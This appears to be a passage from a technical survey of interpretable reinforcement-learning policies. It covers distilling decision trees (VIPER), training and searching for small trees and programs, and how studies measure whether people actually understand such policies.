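A logic rule lists the conditions for an action, such as "brake if there is an x such that x is a pedestrian, x is ahead and x is close". This rule works for any number of pedestrians, whereas a decision tree would need separate inputs for each. Fuzzy rules allow conditions to be partly true. A speed of 80 km/h might count as "high" to degree 0.7, for example. The policy then blends the actions of all rules that apply to some degree.

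Some policies are graphs in which each node is a mode of behaviour, such as "fetch the parcel" or "deliver it", and each arrow gives the condition for changing mode. This gives the policy a simple memory.

Programs can combine several of these forms. *Scheduling That Speaks* prints a complete program for a factory where each job consists of operations on particular machines, and the goal is to finish all jobs as early as possible. With its abbreviations spelled out, it reads:

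```
if 1.00 + 0.79·load − 0.84·machines + 1.20·operations
        − 0.84·jobs − 1.84·shortest > 0:
    choose the job with the most work remaining
else if −1.11 − 0.24·load + 1.66·machines + 1.35·operations
        − 1.98·jobs + 1.46·shortest > 0:
    choose the job with the fewest operations remaining
else:
    choose the job with the shortest processing time
```

Here "machines" and "operations" are the shares of machines and operations that are available. The other inputs measure the balance of the machines' loads, of the jobs' remaining times and of the shortest remaining operations.

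When all five inputs are 0.5, the first sum is about 0.24, so the program chooses the job with the most work remaining. If "jobs" rises to 0.9, both sums are negative, and the program switches to the shortest processing time. If "shortest" rises to 0.9 instead, the first sum is negative and the second positive, so it chooses the job with the fewest operations remaining.

The program has 12 numbers, three more than the MountainCar formula, and it isn't obvious why they have these values. It is readable largely because its actions are scheduling rules that factories already use. This also limits the program, because it can only pick one of three such rules, even if a better choice exists.

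### Distillation with VIPER

Distillation trains a simple policy, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. The obvious method is to record the teacher's actions and fit a tree to them, but then the tree learns only from states that the teacher visits. An older algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, solves this by letting the student act and recording what the teacher would have done in the same states. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, add a way to concentrate on the decisions that matter most. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

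1. Train a neural network as the teacher. Ideally it also estimates Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the teacher.
2. Let the teacher control the agent for several episodes, and record each state together with the teacher's action.
3. Draw a new sample from the records in which states with a higher weight appear more often, and fit a decision tree to it with CART, a standard tree-fitting algorithm.
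4. Let the new tree control the agent. For every state it reaches, record the action the teacher would have chosen, and add these examples to the old ones.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and keep the best of the trees.

The weight of a state is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the return the teacher expects from s, and the minimum is over all actions. If two actions have values of 10 and 9.9, the weight is 0.1, and a tree that picks the wrong one loses almost nothing. If the values are 10 and −50, the weight is 60. The second state is therefore 600 times as likely to be drawn for the sample, and the tree will use its limited number of tests to get that decision right.

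The weight is based on the worst possible mistake. If three actions have values of 10, 9.9 and −50, the weight is 60, even if the tree only ever confuses the first two, which reduces the value by only 0.1. Some of the tree's tests may therefore only help it choose between actions that are almost equally good.

Some networks output only action probabilities and don't estimate the return. For these, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability in place of Q. If the teacher gives two actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the weight is about 0.4, and for 0.999 and 0.001 it is about 6.9. But these weights measure how strongly the teacher prefers an action, which may not reflect how much the choice affects the return.

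Bastani and colleagues use a small example to show why agreement with the teacher is a bad target on its own. In a simplified version, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The teacher walks left and, just before the end, turns down a side passage to a prize of 30. A student that always walks left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at that turn, but earns nothing. A student that always walks right disagrees at almost every step, but reaches a prize of 29.5 at the other end. The second student is better when disagreements are measured by the reward they lose, even though simply counting them favours the first.

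They also prove a limit on how much worse a student trained with these weights can perform than its teacher. This bound grows roughly in proportion to the length of the episode, while DAgger's can grow with the square of the length. But the proof requires a convex loss, which decision trees lack, so the guarantee doesn't apply to VIPER itself.

The weights made a large difference in Pong, an Atari game resembling table tennis. VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes to reach the perfect score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. The teacher took the screen image as input, but the tree received numbers such as the ball's position and velocity. Distillation is useful here because a student can learn from a teacher whose inputs would be unreadable. However, something still has to extract those numbers from the screen when the tree plays.

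Whether the result is readable depends on the task. A tree with three nodes was enough to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart. The Pong tree has 769 nodes, which would fill about 15 pages at one node per line. A tree that controls a simulated running robot called half-cheetah has 9,757 nodes, which would fill nearly 200 pages. Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that a computer can check, and 769 nodes are few for that purpose.

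VIPER also shows how easily people confuse replacing a network with describing it. Saulières classes its trees as surrogates, and Bewley criticises the paper for using a tree to prove properties of the black box. But Bastani and colleagues make their claims about the tree, and mention a failure they found in a tree but not in its teacher. Milani and colleagues note that after such a conversion people can still read only the approximation, not the original policy.

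VIPER needs a good teacher and a setting where partly trained trees can act safely, because it has to observe which states they reach. A simulator is suitable, but testing partly trained trees on patients would be unacceptable.

### When the teacher is too complicated to copy

A small tree may be unable to copy the teacher, and the best small tree may behave quite differently from it. Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, built a test for this called PotholeWorld. An agent drives 50 units along a three-lane road, and its only input is the distance it has travelled. The first lane is smooth but gives 10% less reward per unit. The other two give the full reward, but a pothole appears in one of them every one to two units, and each pothole subtracts 5 from the reward.

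An expert learns where the potholes are and switches lanes to avoid them. A decision tree needs dozens of tests to copy this. If it can make only one or two, its best policy is to stay in the slow first lane and earn a reward of 45 out of a possible 50. VIPER trained its small trees to imitate the expert, and they drove into potholes because the expert's examples didn't show that the slow lane was the best choice for a tree that small.

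*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) gives the general explanation that a student may waste its limited capacity copying the teacher in parts of the state space that hardly affect the reward. A larger tree can copy more of the teacher, including its quirks. In another of Topin and colleagues' tests, an agent makes items that require other items. VIPER and a method that learns trees directly earned the same average reward, but VIPER's trees were larger on all but the smallest versions of the task, and the difference grew with task size.

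### Training a tree directly

Most methods for training neural networks use gradients. They calculate how a tiny change in each of the network's numbers would affect the result, and change all the numbers slightly in the direction that improves it. This doesn't work for an ordinary decision tree. Moving a threshold from 0.0600 to 0.0601 usually changes no decision, so the gradient is zero, and at the few points where a decision does change, the result jumps.

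One solution is to train a soft tree and harden it afterwards. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, replace each yes-or-no test with

μ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(β·x − φ)))

where β·x is a weighted sum of the inputs, φ is the threshold and α controls how sharp the test is. Near the threshold, μ might be 0.7, and the output is then 70% of one branch's answer and 30% of the other's. Small changes in the threshold now have small effects, so gradients work.

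They also compared two ways of training such trees, using a tree with one threshold on a line of numbered states. Q-learning, which fits estimates of the return, created extra points where the threshold could get stuck. Policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions, had a single best point at the correct threshold, so they recommend policy gradients.

A soft tree is difficult to read because every test uses all the inputs and every leaf contributes to every decision. To harden it, Silva and colleagues keep only the input with the largest weight in each test, rescale the threshold, and give each leaf a single action. If a test has weights of 0.6 on height and 0.5 on speed, the hardened version uses only height. Hardening can ruin a good policy. In a simulated moon landing, it reduced the average reward from 97.9 to −88.

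Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) avoid hardening with a method called SYMPOL, described in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*. The tree uses yes-or-no tests throughout training, and only the gradient calculation is approximate.

Each test stores a preference score and a threshold for every input, and uses the input with the highest score. Suppose this input is 0.3 above its threshold. SYMPOL puts the difference into the same S-shaped curve that soft trees use, gets 0.57, and rounds it to 1, so the whole state goes down one branch. When it calculates the gradient, it ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the curve, about 0.24. This standard trick is called a straight-through estimator. A 2026 account of the method, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, also stresses that the model is equivalent to a standard decision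 tree at every point in training.

SYMPOL still uses a neural network during training, as a critic that estimates how good each state is. The critic can be as complicated as necessary because it doesn't choose the actions, and the finished agent doesn't need it. After training, the method removes any test whose answer follows from earlier tests. The pruned trees average about 50 nodes and fit on roughly a page.

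Training is less stable than with a network, because changing the test at the top of the tree can send many states down different branches and so change most of the policy at once. To reduce this instability, Marton and colleagues collect more experience before each update as training goes on, and combine more examples in each step. The final tree is exactly the one SYMPOL trained, but it isn't necessarily the best tree of its size, because the gradients are still approximate.

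### Making the agent ask questions

Topin and colleagues change the task and leave the learning algorithm mostly alone. In an iterative bounding Markov decision process, the policy receives a lower and an upper bound for each input instead of the state, and it must query the inputs to narrow those bounds.

For the car in MountainCar, the velocity starts with bounds of −0.07 and 0.07. Suppose the true velocity is 0.02:

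1. The policy asks whether the velocity is above the midpoint of the bounds, which is 0. It is, so the bounds become 0 and 0.07.
2. The policy asks whether it is above a point six-sevenths of the way up, which is 0.06. It isn't, so the bounds become 0 and 0.06.
3. The policy pushes right. The car moves, and the bounds go back to −0.07 and 0.07.

Each question carries a small penalty, so the policy learns to avoid unnecessary ones. A neural network can choose both the questions and the pushes, but because its only input is the bounds, its behaviour is equivalent to a decision tree. A program can write out this tree by starting with the widest bounds and checking what the network chooses. If the network chooses a question, the program adds a test and repeats the procedure for both possible answers. If the network chooses a real action, the program adds a leaf. In this example, the result could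 be the five-node tree from earlier, which pushes left below 0, pushes right from 0 to 0.06, and coasts above 0.06.

The tree reproduces the network's behaviour exactly, and the designer can limit the tree's depth by capping the number of questions before a decision. In PotholeWorld, agents trained this way learned to stay in the smooth lane when their trees were too shallow to avoid the potholes.

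Learning becomes harder, however, because the bounds return to their widest after every real action and so don't show whether the action led somewhere good. Topin and colleagues address this by training a second network that takes the full state as input and estimates future rewards, though the policy itself still has no access to the full state. *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (2023) treats this as a problem of partial observability, and shows that it disappears when the task is a set of separate predictions, where actions don't affect the next state.

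Marton and colleagues say that Topin and colleagues' method scales poorly and suits only very simple tasks. Topin and colleagues' experiments don't contradict this, since the tasks were balancing a pole with a tree of depth two, PotholeWorld, which has a single input, and the item-making task, which has at most ten yes-or-no inputs.

### Searching for programs

A program's structure has no gradient either, because it changes in discrete steps, such as adding or removing an "if". According to Xiong and colleagues, an influential method by Verma and colleagues (2018) first trains a neural network and then searches for a program that makes similar decisions.

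*Scheduling That Speaks* uses no teacher. It starts with one program and creates several variants by replacing a random part, such as a scheduling rule or a whole "if" block. It then keeps each variant's structure fixed and tunes its numbers with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose which numbers to try next. The best program, old or new, becomes the starting point for the next round. The paper reports good results after as few as 100 episodes in total.

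Such a search is practical only if the language is small. Someone has to choose the inputs and actions in advance. If they leave out something important, such as whether a machine will soon need maintenance, no program in the language can take it into account.

### Search with a guarantee

If designers have a complete model of the task, they can calculate how good a policy is without running it. The model has to list a finite number of states and give the probability of every outcome of every action. Model checkers such as Storm can then compute the best possible policy and its exact value. This policy is usually a huge table, and turning it into a small decision tree is a separate problem.

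The straightforward approach, copying one optimal table into a tree, can give a needlessly large result because there may be many optimal policies. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, report tasks where the policy that Storm happened to find didn't fit into a tree of depth five, although another optimal policy fitted into one of depth two. Their tool, dtPaynt, looks for the best tree of a given depth:

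1. Find the best policy in the current set, ignoring the limit on depth.
2. If it is no better than the best tree found so far, discard the whole set.
3. Otherwise, use a logic solver to check whether a tree of the required depth can express the policy. If so, save the tree as the best so far.
4. If not, split the set into smaller ones and repeat the process for each.

In one example, a robot in a slippery maze needs 12.8 steps on average to reach the exit under the best policy, which requires a tree of depth four. With the best tree of depth two, the robot needs 13.3 steps and avoids a staircase-shaped part of the maze. If it slips into that part anyway, it may keep walking into a wall until it happens to slip in a useful direction. This looks silly to a reader who doesn't know that the robot rarely gets there.

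Other tools encode the whole problem as a set of equations with whole-number variables and give it to a general solver. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) does this, and finds that VIPER's trees don't offer the best trade-off between size and performance. Xiong and colleagues say this approach handles roughly 1,000 to 10,000 states. Their method, SPOT, is faster because it alternates between evaluating the current tree and finding an improved one. It can guarantee the best answer at each step, but this doesn't guarantee the best tree overall.

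### A robot on a hillside

Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, let the user decide how much performance to give up for a smaller tree. If V is the best value any policy can achieve from the starting state, and V_T is the value of the tree, their tool guarantees that

|V_T − V| ≤ ε

In one example, a robot on a small grid has to reach a repair site without hitting an obstacle. It can move in four directions, but the ground slopes, so every move has a 10% chance that the robot slides south instead. The value is the probability that the robot arrives safely.

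An earlier version of the tool turned the optimal policy into a tree with 33 nodes that gave the right action for every state. Many of these instructions were unnecessary. For example, a robot that follows the optimal policy never enters the column at x = 0, so the tree doesn't need to be correct for those states. The new version omits unnecessary instructions like these, which reduced the tree to 21 nodes with no loss in value.

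With ε set to 0.001, the tree shrank to five nodes (two tests and three actions). Under this policy, the robot goes up to the top edge, then right to the far edge, and then down. The policy is easy to remember but slightly riskier than the optimal one, because in some places the robot goes up where going right would be safer, and it might slide into an obstacle. On average, this causes at most one extra failure in 1,000 attempts.

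The tool begins with a policy that allows several equally good actions in many states, so that the tree can use whichever keeps it simplest. It removes states that don't matter, and tries more drastic cuts if the user allows some loss. Then it calculates the value of the finished tree, and if the loss exceeds ε, it goes back to a more cautious version. Kinská and colleagues found that the tool's trees were at most half the size of those from dtNESt, its strongest competitor, on 23 of 38 benchmark problems, and about a tenth the size on 10 of them.

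The guarantee has limits that a reader of the small tree could easily miss. It applies only from the starting state. If a worker puts the robot down at x = 0, even the 21-node tree may lead to bad actions, because nobody checked its actions there. The guarantee also depends on the model. If rain raises the chance of sliding to 20%, the loss could be much greater than 0.001.

Finally, ε limits the average loss but not how bad a single failure is. The tool saves space by ignoring states that the robot rarely reaches, but in safety-critical work these may be the ones people care about most. A designer can penalize rare disasters much more heavily in the model or require separate guarantees for them.

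With ε at 0.01, almost half the benchmark problems needed only a single node, meaning one action for every state. To understand such a policy, the reader still has to know which actions are possible in each state, because the agent picks an available action at random when the chosen one isn't available. The single-node results may also mean that some of these benchmarks are too easy to be good evidence about larger tasks.

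### Which route fits which project

Only distillation can produce a description of an existing network, because direct training and search produce new policies that may have little in common with it. Even VIPER needs changes for this purpose. It collects the states that the tree reaches when in control, but someone who wants to understand the network's behaviour cares more about the states that the network reaches.

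For a replacement, the choice of method depends largely on what the designers have. If they have a finite model that they trust, a search is a sensible first step because it shows how good a tree of a given size can be. If they have only a simulator, they can train a tree directly. If a good network already exists, distillation is also worth trying, but it may train a very small tree to imitate the wrong behaviour, as in PotholeWorld.

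Readable policies are hardest to obtain when a project has only old records. Researchers can't try out a sepsis policy on patients while training it, which rules out VIPER's later rounds and ordinary direct training. They could use the records to estimate how patients move between the AI Clinician's 750 states, and then search for a small tree. The search tool would report a precise guarantee, but only for the estimated model, which any confounding in the records would still affect.

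## Measuring how interpretable a policy is

Papers that present a readable policy often just print it and call it interpretable. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) point out in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* that researchers had never systematically tested this claim for policies written as programs. They suspect that cost was the obstacle, since participants would have to know how to program. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe the usual attitude as "you'll know it when you see it". They accept this as a first check, but it can't show whether one readable policy is easier to understand than another, or whether anyone can use the policy for the task at hand.

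### Three levels of evidence

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they come to real use. In **application-grounded** evaluation, real users do the real task, or part of it. To evaluate a sepsis adviser this way, researchers could have intensive-care doctors review cases with the policy in front of them, and count how many bad recommendations the doctors catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim want researchers to compare the result with how well human-written explanations help others do the same task. A printed decision tree might help doctors more than no explanation, but much less than two sentences from a colleague.

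An experiment like this can show that a policy helps these people with this task, but it doesn't show which property of the policy helped. The result also may not hold for other tasks.

In **human-grounded** evaluation, people do a simplified task. They can be members of the public, which makes the experiment cheaper and allows a bigger sample. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three designs:

- In a forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the better one.
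- In forward simulation, they get a policy and a state and have to predict the action. The right answer is whatever the policy does, even if that is a mistake.
- In counterfactual simulation, they also get the action, and have to say what would need to change for the policy to choose a different one.

The last two tests can give different results for the same policy. Suppose the car in MountainCar is at position −0.5, moving right at 0.02, and the policy pushes right. The reader is asked how fast the car would have to go before the policy coasts. Anyone can read the answer, 0.06, off the five-node tree. With the nine-number formula, the reader has to work out where two scores become equal, which is at about 0.067. Someone who can multiply but can't solve an equation would pass the forward test on the formula and fail this one.

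Human-grounded experiments establish whether people can perform a particular mental task with a policy, but researchers still have to assume that the task matters to a doctor treating a patient.

**Functionally-grounded** evaluation involves no people. Researchers calculate a proxy measure of interpretability, such as the number of leaves in a decision tree. This shows only that the policy scores well on that measure. Doshi-Velez and Kim think such evaluation is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the measure or the type of model. They also accept it when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

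To connect the levels, they imagine a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method, where each cell records how well the method worked for that task. Patterns in the table might show what makes a policy understandable, and so which proxies to trust. But every cell needs its own experiment. With 20 tasks, 10 methods and 30 people per cell, filling the table would take 6,000 participants if each person took part in only one experiment.

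### Forty thousand policies

In 2024, Kohler and colleagues complained that there were too few tools for comparing readable policies of different kinds, such as a tree and a program. Their 2025 study, also the source of the nine-number formula, offers one that uses two proxies for simulatability. The time a computer needs to choose an action stands for the work of following one decision, and the policy's size in bytes stands for the work of reading the whole policy.

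Kohler and colleagues started with neural networks trained on 16 tasks. Eight were simple control problems such as MountainCar and a moon landing, four were simulated robots, and four were Atari games in which the input described the objects on the screen instead of giving pixels. They then trained simpler policies to imitate the networks, using 15 forms: a linear rule, decision trees in five sizes, oblique trees in the same five sizes, and small neural networks in four sizes. Repeated training runs produced about 40,000 policies, about 35,000 of them for the simple control problems and only 400 for the Atari games.

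Before timing the policies, Kohler and colleagues rewrote each one as plain Python code that spells out every operation in sequence, which they call unfolding. Without this step, the timings would have mostly reflected differences in software, because a library can compute a whole layer of a network in one fast operation, while a tree may run its tests one after another. The MountainCar formula, for example, changes from a call to a saved model into three lines of arithmetic and a few comparisons. They then measured the policies over 100 episodes each on identical processors.

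Unfolding was essential because, without it, policies of the same kind got almost the same scores regardless of how many parameters they had. This result contradicts earlier evidence that a tree's size affects how easily people understand it.

Unfolded trees took less time per decision than unfolded networks. But a network's code could be smaller than that of a tree with a similar number of parameters, because the tree's code has to include every branch even though each decision follows only one path.

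No single kind of policy offered the best balance between reward and interpretability on every task, by either measure. A small network gave the best compromise in the moon landing, and a tree did in Pong. Greater interpretability didn't always reduce reward. In the moon landing, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing any reward. In Pong, policies needed a minimum level of interpretability to win, and Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can help a policy perform well in new situations.

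Policies that learned only from the states their teacher visited did worse than those that also learned from states they reached themselves. On average, the simple policies nearly always matched their teachers on the control problems, but not on the robots or the Atari games.

None of the policies solved Seaquest, an Atari game whose state consists of 180 values, but fairly readable policies solved Pong, which has 20, and the half-cheetah robot, which has 17. Kohler and colleagues also fitted a model that predicts how interpretable the good policies for a task will be. The number of values in the state was the most important predictor of both decision time, with 81% of the total importance, and policy size, with 36%.

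A readable policy may still be able to play Seaquest, despite the failure there. The study's trees, listed at 4 to 128 nodes, all learned by imitation. As PotholeWorld showed, a small tree that imitates an expert can miss a good policy that would fit in a tree of the same size.

The last experiment compared the two proxies with verification time, which is how long a computer takes to prove something about a policy. An example query is whether the moon lander would push itself downwards in any state close to the ground. Kohler and colleagues generated 500 random queries per task and timed the cases in which the solver proved that no state matched the query. Verification time fell exponentially as interpretability rose on either proxy. They tested only small networks because proofs about trees need different software, so the times would not be comparable.

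### Does processor time measure human effort?

A processor multiplies 30.830 by 0.02 almost as quickly as it checks whether 0.02 is below 0.06. A person might need ten seconds for the multiplication and one for the comparison. The processor's decision time therefore probably understates how much easier a small tree is to follow than a formula. It also probably makes a huge tree look easier to follow than it is, because the processor jumps straight to the right branch while a person has to search through 40 pages for it.

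Measuring size in bytes can penalize readable code. The test `if velocity < 0.06:` is easier to understand than `if s[1] < 0.06:`, but it gets a worse score because it takes up 19 bytes instead of 15. Unfolding also removes shortcuts that help people. "Do this for each of the 20 machines" is a single instruction to a reader, but it becomes 20 instructions when unfolded. Kohler and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty with loops whose length depends on the state, since the size of the unfolded policy would then change during an episode.

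Neither measure reflects whether the inputs are meaningful. Replacing "velocity" with "feature 7" throughout a tree would not change its decision time and would barely change its size.

Kohler and colleagues consider their method validated because its conclusions are similar to those of older user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than models with equations. But those studies were about classifiers, including ones that predict protein function, and a classifier doesn't have to act over hundreds of steps. The studies also compared whole families of models. Even if trees are generally easier to understand than networks, the faster of two trees isn't necessarily the easier one to understand.

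The two proxies also rank trees and networks differently. Trees score better on decision time, which matches the user studies, but networks sometimes score better on size, which matches Lipton's remark that a compact network can be easier to take in than a deep tree. If both rankings count as support for the method, this part of the validation could hardly have failed. The check on policies of different sizes was more demanding, and the policies failed it before they were unfolded.

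The link with verification time is not strong evidence about how well people understand a policy either. A network with more units takes longer to run, takes up more bytes and is harder to verify, so all three would rise together even if none were related to human understanding.

Still, the proxies are good for ruling policies out. Nobody will work through 66,816 multiplications by hand, and no experiment is needed to show that. The proxies are also quick enough to compute for 40,000 policies. Researchers still need a study in which people read a sample of those policies, to check whether they misunderstand the slow and long ones more often.

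### Counting leaves and asking a language model

Bastani et al., Topin et al. and Marton et al. use an older proxy, the number of nodes or leaves in a tree. It is a reasonable way to compare trees of similar shape with the same inputs. But it can't compare a tree with a formula, and it can be misleading even when comparing trees.

The average number of tests per decision, over the states the agent visits, would be worth reporting alongside the number of leaves, because trees with the same number of leaves can differ in how quickly they are followed. A balanced tree with eight leaves needs three tests for every decision. A tree that arranges its eight leaves as a list, where each test either ends in an action or leads to the next test, can need up to seven. But if 90% of the states the agent meets end at the first test, the list needs at most 1.6 tests on average and is quicker to follow most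 of the time.

Bashir and colleagues use a language model as a substitute for human readers. One copy of GPT-4 receives a program and explains it in plain English, under instructions not to go line by line or use programming jargon. A second copy checks the explanation for jargon. A third gets only the explanation and a description of the programming language, and tries to write the program again. It has five attempts, of which the best counts. The score for a set of programs is

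average of B(π, π′)

where π is an original program, π′ is the rebuilt one, and B measures how similarly they behave, from 0 to 1.

They first tried this on ten ordinary programs, for tasks such as sorting and calculating square roots. For each task they also tested a deliberately confusing program from the International Obfuscated C Code Contest. The system rebuilt all the ordinary programs and none of the confusing ones.

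The second test used 20 policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players collect resources, train units and fight. Another program had written these policies automatically. Bashir and colleagues padded them with useless lines that left their behaviour unchanged, and measured how often the rebuilt policy chose the same actions as the original and got the same result against the same opponents:

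| What they compared with the original policy | Same actions | Same match results |
|---|---|---|
| Policy rebuilt from the original | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| Policy rebuilt after adding 10 useless lines | 86.6% | 70.5% |
| Policy rebuilt after adding 23 useless lines | 73.2% | 49.0% |
| Another of the 20 policies, picked at random | 73.3% | 61.5% |

With 23 useless lines, the explanation was no more helpful than picking another policy at random. For ten policies written by people, the share of actions also fell, from 98% to 92% and then 85%.

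Clutter clearly affects the score, and it bothers human readers as well. But Bashir and colleagues assumed that padded programs are less interpretable, and never compared the scores with what people understood. They still consider user studies the gold standard, and warn that GPT-4 may have more knowledge of strategy games than the beginners who are supposed to learn from a program, or too little knowledge of an unusual programming language. A stronger model would probably also reconstruct some of the baffling programs, which would raise their scores even if people found them no easier to understand.

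A high score can also hide a misunderstanding. One of the MicroRTS policies uses a nested loop to prioritize training workers over everything else. The rebuilt version lacked the inner loop and therefore the explicit priority, but it behaved identically in the tests. Early in a match, the player has neither the buildings nor the resources for the competing actions, so it trains workers first anyway. If a match began with more of both, the two programs might behave quite differently.

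### What people can do with a readable policy

Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three policies for balancing a pole on a moving cart: a decision tree, a list of rules, and a neural network with its weights simplified to make the arithmetic easier. For each policy, participants worked out the action in five states and then rated how interpretable and usable the policy was. They rated the tree and the list well above the network and finished faster with both, and these differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

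This supports the ranking by decision time, and here the models were policies. But there was only one policy of each kind. The paper also reports ratings and times but not how many answers were right, so people may have answered quickly but incorrectly.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes a much larger series of randomized experiments, with 3,800 participants, that measured how well people could simulate a model separately from how well they used its predictions. The models all made the same predictions but differed in how many inputs they had and whether participants could see their workings. As expected, participants were best at simulating a clear model with few inputs. However, they were no better at following that model when doing so was to their advantage. Participants who could see a model's workings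 were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

These models only made predictions, but someone supervising an agent also has to notice when a particular recommendation is wrong, often while distracted by a screen full of correct arithmetic. The doctors who spotted the asthma rule had an easier task because they could take their time judging a general rule and already knew that asthma was dangerous. So a good result in forward simulation is poor evidence that people will catch errors as they happen.

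The *ReShap* study tested forward simulation. Fifty people saw a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man whose inputs are 16 unnamed features of the screen image. They answered four questions about which action the tree would choose and then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The paper shows their accuracy, times and ratings only as charts.

A more serious problem is that nobody could answer the questions using the tree in the paper, because each question gives values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the tree begins by testing feature 13. The values do fit a tree in an earlier paper by two of the same authors, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025). That paper reports a study with the same design and 30 participants, all of whom had some training in reinforcement learning. The participants in the newer study probably used the older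 tree too, although the newer paper describes the questions as based on the new one.

The second question shows what they had to do. Feature 2 is 6,187.522, feature 4 is 765.015 and feature 12 is 6,892.513. With the older tree, the answer takes three steps:

1. Is feature 12 at most 14,173.283? Yes.
2. Is feature 4 at most 2,304.729? Yes.
3. Is feature 2 at most 6,694.608? Yes, so the tree chooses action 7.

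Getting this wrong would be a bad sign, but someone who had never heard of Ms. Pac-Man could get it right. *ReShap* used a language model to put one of the new tree's decisions into words, and the explanation was that feature 13 was above its threshold while features 7 and 11 were below theirs. *ReShap* lists the features' lack of meaning as a limitation.

The trees in the paper are also cut off after three tests to make them readable, but its performance figures come from the full trees. Even if the questions had matched, people would have been reading a different policy from the one that earned the reward.

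*ReShap* also produced a tree for the moon landing, where the inputs are physical quantities. One branch fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than 0.1 and its rate of turn is no more than 0.02. A reader can consider whether that is a sensible way to land, so an experiment with this tree could have tested whether people spot a bad rule. The Ms. Pac-Man tree hardly allows such a test.

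*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) used a more relatable task, a simulated disaster rescue in which two AI agents, a medic and an engineer, clear rubble and save victims. Participants watched the simulation, read explanations in plain English, judged whether these were reasonable and helpful, and chose the agent's next move "according to the explanation".

That wording makes the explanation the standard for the right answer. The decision trees that imitated these agents matched 83% to 100% of their actions, depending on the agent and its behaviour. A participant who perfectly followed an explanation based on the least accurate tree would still be wrong about the agent roughly one time in six. To find out whether participants understand the agent, researchers have to compare participants' answers with what the agent does.

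In *InterPReT*, Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026) asked people to predict something broader than the next action. They had 34 people, 29 of whom had little or no experience developing AI, teach a car to drive in a racing game. Half gave demonstrations and instructions such as "Stay within the grey track". A language model turned the instructions into a structured policy with named quantities, such as a desired speed, and showed the person a summary in English. The other half gave only demonstrations, and a plain neural network learned from them.

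Both kinds of policy drove about equally well on the training track, averaging speeds of around 50 on the study's scale. On new tracks, the structured policies were faster than the network policies by about 8. But participants' ratings of how well their car would do on other tracks averaged 4.5 with the structured policy and 3.9 with the network, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The readable summary didn't noticeably help people foresee the main advantage of the policy they had taught. With 17 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect. The summary described the policy's structure and some of its constants, but left out what the car had learned from the demonstrations.

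It did help in another way. One participant read that the car slows down near a sharp corner, which the policy represents as "border=1", and wrote a new instruction to accelerate whenever "border" was below 0.4. The system added exactly that condition to the policy. The participant knew enough about the policy to change it, even if they may not have been able to predict the car's lap times.

### Testing a claim of interpretability

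Someone who has to judge a claim that a policy is interpretable can start with cheap checks and go on to experiments only if the policy passes:

1. Get the exact policy that will choose the actions, along with whatever computes its inputs. Run the printed version and the deployed version on the same recorded states. If they ever disagree, people are reading the wrong policy.
2. Write down who will read the policy, what they need to find out and how long they will have.
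3. Count the tests or calculations per decision, on average and at worst, and the total length. Ask an intended reader to say what each input means. These checks can rule a policy out, but passing them doesn't show that people understand it.
4. Give people like the intended readers some states, including rare and dangerous ones, and ask what the policy will do and what would change its mind. Mark the answers against the deployed policy.
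5. Plant faults. For instance, reverse one test in half of the copies, and see whether people who read the policy find the fault more often than people who only watch the agent.

The fourth step needs a comparison group that hasn't seen the policy, because some agents are easy to predict without it. One of the Ms. Pac-Man agents in *ReShap* took the same action in every recorded state, so the tree fitted to it was a single leaf, and anyone who had watched the agent for a minute could have predicted its actions.

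Studies with few participants give imprecise results. If 12 out of 15 people answer a question correctly, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 96%. People's ratings of their own understanding are a poor substitute for counting correct answers. In Towers and colleagues' study, people who felt they understood an explanation did hardly any better than the rest.

A claim that a policy is interpretable is weak if its only support is the name of a model family, as in "it's a decision tree", or a single example chosen by the seller. It is also weak if the policy's inputs are numbered rather than named, or if the study participants were the developers' colleagues. A comparison with only a full-sized neural network is weak evidence too. Silva and colleagues' participants would have refused to work through such a network, so almost any policy would have looked good beside it.

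## What transparency costs in performance

A policy that people fully understand may perform worse than a neural network, and many researchers assume that some loss is unavoidable. The size of the loss matters, since no hospital would accept extra deaths in exchange for a more readable policy.

### A chart with no data behind it

The best-known chart of this trade-off appeared in a call for proposals on explainable AI from DARPA, the US military's research agency. It places types of model along a curve, with neural networks at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end. Rudin objects that the chart is not based on data and that its axes have no units. A real experiment would have to specify which algorithms it compared, and comparing a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would be unfair.

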